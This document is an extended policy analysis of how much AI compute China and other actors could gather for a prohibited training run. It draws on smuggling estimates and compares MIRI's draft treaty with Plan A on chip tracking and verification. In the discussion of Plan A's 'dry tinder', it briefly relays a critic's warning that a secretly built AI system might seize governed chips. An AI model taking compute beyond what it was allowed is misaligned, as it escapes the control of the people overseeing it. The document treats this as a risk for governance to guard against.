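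Cambricon aims to produce 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* (Tom's Hardware). It competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and needs the same scarce memory. If Cambricon meets the target with chips no faster than its main 2025 model, those chips will add about 130,000 H100e.

### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

Epoch AI began its April 2026 study with indictments and press investigations. The cases it lists total about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that.

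In the larger of two suspected smuggling cases, US prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In the other case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

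Epoch AI then estimated the total in two ways:

- **From the chips that left legal channels.** It discounted the known cases for allegations that might be false, then scaled them up for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
- **From the chips on sale in China.** It multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass sellers. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

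Both methods estimate the same chips, so adding the results would count them twice. Epoch AI ran each method as a simulation with random inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to the first. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, and the 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The least certain input is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Before any discount for false allegations, the 282,000 known H100e would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling is detected and 2.8 million if 10% is.

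The combined range is also narrower than either original range, partly because of averaging. If both methods err in the same direction, perhaps because they draw on some of the same press reports, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Why the smuggling counts differ

Tavenner, introducing CSET's research on chip tracking, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is close to the 466,000 chips estimated by Epoch AI's model, which are equivalent to 660,000 H100e. The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100e.

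The best-known earlier estimate covers only 2024. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also used a simulation that extrapolated from known cases. As a separate check, the researchers found 132 online listings in China for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for 2024, so the two studies largely agree about that year. Epoch AI's total is much higher because it also includes an estimated 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025.

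C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, counted only what it could document. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the shipments would contain 335 to 450 chips. C4ADS therefore documented roughly a thousandth of the number Epoch AI estimates. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, so they prove that smuggling happens but provide little information about its scale.

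The newest figure, from the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is higher than any of these. The article states that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million H100e if they were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all Blackwells, which do more work per watt. SemiAnalysis keeps much of the underlying data for its subscribers, but some of the evidence is public. Customs records for 2026 point to at least $11 billion of servers, probably containing AI chips, that reached China through other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a gap in trade records for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

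The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many of the servers contained AI chips. If the whole $11 billion was spent on eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought about 550,000 H100e. The real number is probably lower, but smuggling evidently continued into 2026.

| Source | Period | Smuggled chips | H100e |
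|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, documented cases | 2023 to January 2026 | 400–500 | Not given |
| CNAS, median | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 |
| Tavenner, citing an estimate | 2024–25 | Over 450,000 | Not given |
| Epoch AI, median | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, converted from power | Through late 2026 | 720,000–1.1 million | 1.1–1.8 million |

### Rented foreign compute

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is all the US-designed compute available for rent worldwide, not an estimate of Chinese use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that China has access to about 1 million H100e through foreign clouds in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

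That forecast predates the November 2026 remote-access rule, which may cut the figure sharply. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. US-headquartered buyers are largely exempt. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

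*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the US research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that strictly closing off remote access and smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences would widen the US lead over China in compute in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. If the US total stayed the same, these three channels would otherwise supply about half of the compute available to Chinese companies.

Rented chips are a much less secure source of compute for a forbidden training run than owned ones. The Chinese government cannot seize them, and their owner can cut off the customer at any time or give a regulator records of the customer's use. But if nobody intervenes before the run ends, the customer can download the finished model and no longer needs the chips.

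### Adding up the sources

Rented chips do not belong in China's total, because they already count towards the stock of the companies that own them. The table covers chips inside China.

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese production through 2025 | 1.0–1.3 million |
| Smuggled through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Cambricon's production in 2026, if it meets its target | 130,000 |
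| Licensed Nvidia chips in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | Up to 550,000 |

The sum is between 2.4 and 4.5 million H100e. Using Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025, it is around 3 million, or 5% to 8% of the 40 to 60 million that Epoch AI expects worldwide at the end of 2026. Cottier and Bye assume four months between sale and use, so about a third of the year's Chinese production, though counted here, would not yet be running at the end of December.

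Double counting can easily inflate this sum. The 1.5 gigawatts that Nanos and colleagues report probably include most of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, so adding the two would count those chips twice. World sales figures already include smuggled chips, so anyone who adds them to China's share has to subtract them from someone else's.

### From a national total to one training run

If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were in one place and ran at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four and a half days. China's whole stock of 3 million could do it in one day. Neither is possible in practice, because the chips are in many places, belong to many owners and differ in type.

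China's AI chips are widely scattered. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI sites, and Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images that it has about 81,000 H100e in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus had taken only 11% of all the 910C chips sold. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Smuggled chips may be even more widely spread. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, although the two largest alleged smuggling schemes each involved tens of thousands.

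Yet one site can be enough. Horinger alone could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days at 40% utilisation, or 58 days at 25%. The lower utilisation may be more realistic because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* said in 2025 that Chinese chips had many defects and that spreading them among many developers made large training runs harder, though not impossible. Since then, the delivery company Meituan has reportedly claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as one that needs checking. If the accelerators were 910Cs, the cluster had about 38,000 H100e.

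Mixing different chips causes further losses. China's stock includes H20s with slow arithmetic, old A100s, smuggled Blackwells and several kinds of Ascend. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the 950PR, a chip designed for processing prompts that has less than half the memory bandwidth of an H100. A project would probably either use one or two types and leave the rest unused, or let fast chips sometimes sit idle while slower ones finish.

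Most of the chips are already committed to other work, but many may be idle much of the time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that only 10% to 30% of China's installed chips are operating at any given moment. This share is contested, and an error of one percentage point would change the newsletter's estimate of China's total by about 186,000 H100e. If it is even roughly right, a government could take many chips without shutting down the services that depend on them, although some would be idle only at night and their owners would need them during the day.

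Electricity is unlikely to be the limit. Yew and Wen argue that China's power boom could help it narrow the gap with the United States (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's Horinger campus at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, a cluster of 29,000 H100e would need about 61 megawatts, the power of one or two of the campus's buildings.

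The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to go from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation, and the site has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far, including its chips. A project in a hurry would therefore use existing data centres. It would also need engineers who can run a large cluster, and in China most of them work for the companies that own the chips.

### Buying and requisition in China

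No one has directly measured what share of a country's compute could be gathered for one training run, but the largest known clusters give some idea. In peacetime, a leading Chinese company or a state programme that bought chips openly could probably gather 50,000 to 150,000 H100e, or 2% to 5% of the 3 million H100e in China. The low end is slightly above Meituan's reported cluster, and the high end is slightly above the top of the range for Horinger.

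A government that took over its companies' chips could assemble much more compute. China's three largest known sites together hold roughly 240,000 H100e, or 8% of the national stock, and the state could use them without moving any servers. China also has a state-led programme to build and coordinate data centres across the country. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and very large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023. Many of them probably hold few AI chips, but the programme gives the state experience of directing computing on a national scale.

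A state might plausibly requisition 10% to 30% of the stock, or 300,000 to 900,000 H100e, within a few months. To reach the upper figure, it would have to take nearly every large cluster in the country. If spreading a training run over about eight sites lost a third of the compute, and utilisation were 25%, 600,000 H100e would take 12 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and about four months to reach 10²⁷.

These fractions apply to the stock in China, which would be all of the world's ungoverned compute if hardware governance covered every chip elsewhere. To stop a state that can requisition a fifth of this stock from completing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, governance would have to reduce the stock from 3 million to about 350,000 H100e, allowing for the same losses. Better control of exported American chips could not achieve that, because Huawei's production in 2026 alone is more than twice that amount.

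Requisition on this scale would be hard to hide. Horinger is already visible in satellite images, and employees and customers would notice if their companies lost their chips. A secret project would rely more on smuggled chips, because their owners already have reason to conceal them. At 25% utilisation, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 47,000 H100e, which is 7% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, or 16% of its lowest figure.

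### Smaller states and non-state groups

A state without its own chip industry has to import, smuggle, rent or seize the chips it needs. Gerut's account of smuggling to Russia mostly concerns ordinary chips for weapons, and the cases with large numbers of AI accelerators all involve China. So there is little direct evidence of how much compute a smaller state could gather.

As a rough estimate from prices and known orders, a smaller state could probably gather 1,000 to 10,000 H100e before sellers or investigators noticed. One broker in Epoch AI's list arranged the sale of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, 10,000 H100s would cost $500 million and 29,000 would cost $1.45 billion. Many governments could afford this, but only the two largest alleged schemes moved much more than 10,000 chips. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so the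 buyer would have to maintain them itself.

Some small states could get far more compute by seizing it. For example, the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run if most of them are at least as fast as H100s. A host government that took over such a site would immediately become a serious contender in frontier training, though everyone would know it had the chips.

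A criminal or terrorist group would be limited by money and by the attention that a large order attracts. With $10 million it could buy about 200 H100s at grey-market prices, but it would still need premises and skilled staff. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take 40 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In 100 days they could perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A wealthy company, by contrast, can buy or rent chips openly until a regulator stops it.

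The table compares the actors, assuming 25% utilisation for all and a further one-third loss for requisition. Each fraction is a share of the same 3 million H100e.

| Actor | H100e for one run | Assemblable fraction | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, by requisition | 300,000–900,000 | 10–30% | 8–23 days |
| China, by peacetime buying | 50,000–150,000 | 2–5% | 1–3 months |
| Smaller state, by purchase | 1,000–10,000 | 0.03–0.3% | 15 months to 13 years |
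| Non-state group | 50–300 | 0.01% or less | More than 40 years |

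## Proposals to cover nearly every chip

Export rules on American chips do not cover Huawei's chips, so keeping China below the compute needed for a prohibited training run requires enforcement inside China. The two most detailed plans for near-total coverage therefore start with an agreement between the United States and China.

The older proposal, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues define ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would let AI advance slowly and delay superintelligence until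 2040.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed up to a shared ceiling that rises over time |
| AI chips | Monitored in clusters above 16 H100e | Registered from the factory to the data centre |
| Research on better methods | Mostly banned | Allowed, but all of it public |

### Why MIRI set the line at 16 chips

Under the treaty, chips with more combined speed than 16 H100s could operate only in a monitored facility. Chips count together if they are in one place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a job together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Developers would need approval for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and could use only methods on an approved list.

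Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and they consider setting a limit too high far worse than setting it too low. They also estimate that some strong models used only slightly more compute than the ban's threshold, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. By the time a treaty took effect, better methods would make a model trained at the limit more capable.

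The 16-chip threshold follows from the limits on training. It makes a forbidden training run very slow on one unmonitored cluster and awkward to organise across many. It also does not affect ordinary people, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and home internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits a second.

No inspectorate could enforce the training ban perfectly, because about 290 H100s can reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and they would be less than 0.001% of a world stock of 44 million H100e. The ban makes more sense as a safety margin, since a state that hid 2,900 H100s could exceed the limit tenfold in 100 days and still be a factor of ten short of 10²⁶ FLOP. That margin now looks thinner than it did in 2025, because Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

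The margin would also shrink every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for training falls by a factor of three each year. The threshold would then have to drop from 16 H100s to less than one after three years, which would bring home computers under the treaty. They also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Such gains are their main argument for restricting research. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

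### Finding and consolidating the existing chips

New chips are easier to cover than existing ones, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips too, because the number of unmonitored chips is what matters.

They also doubt that governments could rely on owners to hand over their chips. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding some back. Checking chips remotely would not solve this, since an owner could decline to install the new firmware.

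Under the treaty, intelligence agencies and police would therefore search for chips. They would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, satellite images, data on power use and tips from whistleblowers, then follow up with challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites). Owners would then consolidate their chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuous physical access. The inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

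This would be an enormous job, because some 32 million H100e were outside the largest known sites in July 2026.

The draft treaty's voting rules could obstruct challenge inspections. An Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, approves these inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If that rule applied to inspections, either country could block a search of its own territory. The treaty would still explicitly allow each country's intelligence agencies to keep looking.

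Consolidation also would not stop a government from breaking the treaty openly. If China gathered its roughly 3 million H100e in monitored facilities and then expelled the inspectors, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP within days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue using existing AI. It relies on sanctions against violators and, if those fail, on other countries disrupting the violator's project.

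### Plan A's hidden project

Plan A would register chip factories, buyers and data centres, and subject all of them to inspection. According to Astral Codex Ten, buyers would also need permission to resell chips, and data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either the United States or China would be able to stop any chip in a registered data centre from working. Cruder off-switches would be used until that technology was ready.

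*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, describes the plan as tracking 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites". In Plan A's scenario of a Chinese covert project, the hidden share is much smaller. The project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. If the untracked 1.5% applied to that stock, 3 million H100e would be hidden. The two figures can both be right if the 1.5% refers to an older stock, since 500,000 is 1.5% of 33 million, roughly what the world had in the first half of 2026.

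Covering 99.75% of chips would not prevent a particular training run, because the hidden 0.25% amounts to 500,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 10²⁶ in six days. If the project split them among eight sites and lost a third of their output, it would still manage 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

Hiding the project might be harder than supplying it. If it used Blackwell chips, it would need about 200,000 of them and about 400 megawatts of power. In the scenario, China builds it beneath a hydroelectric dam.

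### How much slower a starved project would be

Plan A argues that the hidden project could train a large model but would improve it very slowly, because compute drives most progress and the project has so little. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, which is 200 times the hidden project's total.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, gives the group's estimate of the effect. With a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. The estimate comes from a model in which a project divides its compute among experiments, automated researchers and training. Suppose that all of these fall by a factor k, and that research effort falls by a factor m as a result. The project then slows down by a factor N:

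N = (m × k^β)^(1/(1 + β))

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If they never became harder (β = 0), the project would slow by only m. If they became harder very quickly, better methods could not make up for the missing hardware, and the project would slow by the full factor k.

If research effort depends on compute in the same way at every scale, the sixfold figure implies that N is about k^0.78. Suppose a leading company in an unrestricted race would have had 10 million H100e for research. The hidden project has a twentieth of that, so it would be about ten times slower and would need a decade to make a year of the company's progress. The 80% range gives five to fifteen years. Plan A's claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade is therefore plausible on its own assumptions. However, Larsen writes that the team had differing intuitions about covert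 projects and remains substantially uncertain.

### Copying published research

The formula assumes the project has to discover its own methods. But Plan A makes all AI research public, so the project could copy what everyone else discovers. It would then trail a company with 20 times its compute only by as long as it takes methods to improve twentyfold. That is 1.7 years if methods improve sixfold a year, 2.7 years if they improve threefold a year, and 7.4 years if they improve 50% a year.

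So the decade of delay depends on slow algorithmic progress worldwide. Plan A is meant to keep that progress slow by having governed developers improve their models mostly through larger training runs. It also depends on some advances being hard to copy, such as huge collections of reinforcement learning tasks, software tuned to particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale.

Some readers found this too optimistic. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make limits on large data centres useless. This reader wanted to restrict publication and have China and the United States station officials and researchers in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then know about any such algorithm and could run it in secret. One of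 Plan A's writers added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Theft is also a problem because a project that stole a governed developer's weights would skip years of work. A project that distilled a governed model might skip some of that work. Larsen lists whether anyone can establish that theft is preventable as an open question. In the scenario, scaling resumes in January 2030, after both sides become confident in their security. If they never became confident, they would have to remain paused.

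### When a lead does not help

Scher and colleagues think a single ASI could do irreversible harm wherever it first appears, so a large lead would be of little use. Their treaty therefore tries to prevent any project from reaching ASI.

Plan A is most vulnerable to the hidden project during its planned pause. In the mid-2030s, governed developers stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and spend several years making it safe, while the hidden project continues. If the hidden project could already copy every method and was 2.7 years behind when the pause began, further improvements in methods would let it pass that level before 2040.

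The hidden project would still have only 1/400 of the world's compute, so the governed side could run hundreds of times as many copies of an equally capable model. That advantage might be decisive in a contest over industrial output or cyber defence, but it would help little if the hidden project designed a pathogen.

Larsen relays Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder", vast numbers of chips that developers could switch to capability research if the deal collapsed. Another critic warned that a secretly built system might seize some of those chips. Larsen says limiting compute instead of algorithms would address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce.

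But a hidden cluster matters more when there is little governed compute. Under MIRI's treaty, a project with 500,000 H100e could exceed the training limit in about an hour and a half, and no governed developer would be allowed to stay ahead of it. One of Plan A's writers made a similar point about dismantling the chip industry, saying that 100,000 hidden GPUs would confer little advantage under Plan A but might confer more if everyone else had given up AI research. However, if a hidden project could not buy replacements, its chips would wear out, perhaps mostly within five years.

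### Monitoring chips that lack governance features

Both plans must cover tens of millions of chips that have no built-in governance mechanisms. Inspectors could attach devices to the servers instead.

Inspectors could use network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, to keep a tamper-proof record of what enters and leaves each server. The owner would declare which jobs the server had run. Inspectors would choose short stretches of the record at random, repeat the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched. A server that was secretly training a model would produce traffic that no declared job could explain. The owner would have to let the trusted computer use its models and its customers' data, and it is difficult to do this without exposing them to a rival.

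A bandwidth limit is simpler because nobody has to interpret the traffic. It creates the same small groups of chips as a fixed set, but it can be applied to servers already in use. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested this on real accelerators and found that limited bandwidth separates training from inference. It also cites a 2026 prototype by Amodo that uses network cards with their own processors to limit bandwidth for each tray of chips in a rack.

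Running a model takes far less bandwidth than ordinary training. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out about 0.3 megabits a second. In ordinary training, the machines training a 100-billion-parameter model have to exchange about 200 gigabytes after every batch of data, which would take nearly two days at 10 megabits a second.

Methods such as DiLoCo close much of that gap, so the limit would have to be strict. The simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* apply here too, because a throttled group of 16 chips is much like a small site on a slow internet connection. A simulated run of 10²⁵ FLOP took 34 groups at 100 megabits a second but 3,082 at 10 megabits. The stricter limit would also inconvenience honest users. Loading a one-terabyte model onto a server would take nine days, so inspectors would have to supervise faster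 transfers, and models too large for one group would run badly or not at all. Neither limit would stop researchers from running small experiments within a group.

These devices are not ready. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* gives one to two years for developing the verification technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. The devices would allow the data centres to run again. If that is right, a treaty could cover nearly all the known sites before the technology is ready, but only by shutting them down, which few governments would accept.

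No device helps with a site that inspectors have not found, and most of the world's compute is outside the known large sites.

### Unknown stocks and ambiguous evidence

Plan A may assume too small a hidden project. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e. If a sixth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 380,000 H100e would be left at the end of 2028, not counting chips smuggled later or diverted from Huawei's production.

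Inspectors would also find many discrepancies caused by honest errors. If inventories of 200 million H100e were accurate to within 1%, these errors could total 2 million H100e, four times the size of the covert project. Someone would have to decide whether a gap was a clerical mistake or a reason to confront a nuclear power. That person might be reluctant to conclude that a country had cheated, because an accusation could destroy the agreement. Plan A itself acknowledges that the deal might fail if regulators defer too much to companies or if leaders approve safety arguments because they want them to be true.

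One remedy is to use several independent detection methods. Governments could combine security features on chips, two kinds of device attached to servers, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each had an even chance of detecting a hidden project, the chance of all six missing it would be less than 2%. That figure holds only if the methods fail independently, which they would not if the same cautious officials judged all the evidence. Governments could agree in advance on how large a gap triggers an inspection, so that inspections depend less on officials' willingness to order them.

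### The cost to freedom

Critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten answers that they resemble the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections. The blog estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries to the 95th. It also points out that US rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to check their customers' identities, and that hardly anyone objected.

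The comparison works for the paperwork. It works less well for the off-switches, because no government can remotely halt every pharmacy in another country.

Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models from 2030. In exchange, developers would publish their research so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that a government might adopt the ban and ignore the obligation to publish research.

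MIRI's treaty has greater drawbacks, since it would restrict some research and track the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is near, since anyone else would be accepting surveillance of researchers now to avoid a concentration of power that may never happen.

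### Would governments that wanted such a plan still cheat?

Neither plan has much political support yet. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the United States as if a president could order it into a decade-long international regime. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear the owners' claims. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency. Dean and Larsen propose limiting capability research at leading companies to give governments time to set up Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

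One critic of Plan A argued that once governments were frightened enough to sign an agreement, neither the United States nor China would want a covert project, and nobody else could hide 100,000 GPUs. If the world had also dismantled its chip industry, the critic put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70%, and thought other countries would then very likely bomb it. The critic considered Plan A more vulnerable to covert projects than an agreement that dismantled the chip industry.

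Another commenter replied that fear of AI does not remove the incentive to exceed the treaty's limit, because each side can still gain power from AI somewhat stronger than the treaty allows. If both consider AI very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit, and each will then be tempted to go slightly above it.

Which of them is right depends on what governments fear. A leader who believes that a hidden project would probably kill everyone, including its owners, has no reason to start one, but a leader who mainly fears that the other side will win has good reason to sign a treaty and keep a hidden project as a hedge. A government needs less conviction to sign a treaty than to comply when no one is watching, because it can sign in the belief that inspectors will restrain its rival. An agreement meant to last until 2040 would also have to survive several American presidents. A later leader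 could inherit half a million hidden chips without sharing the fear that led to the treaty.
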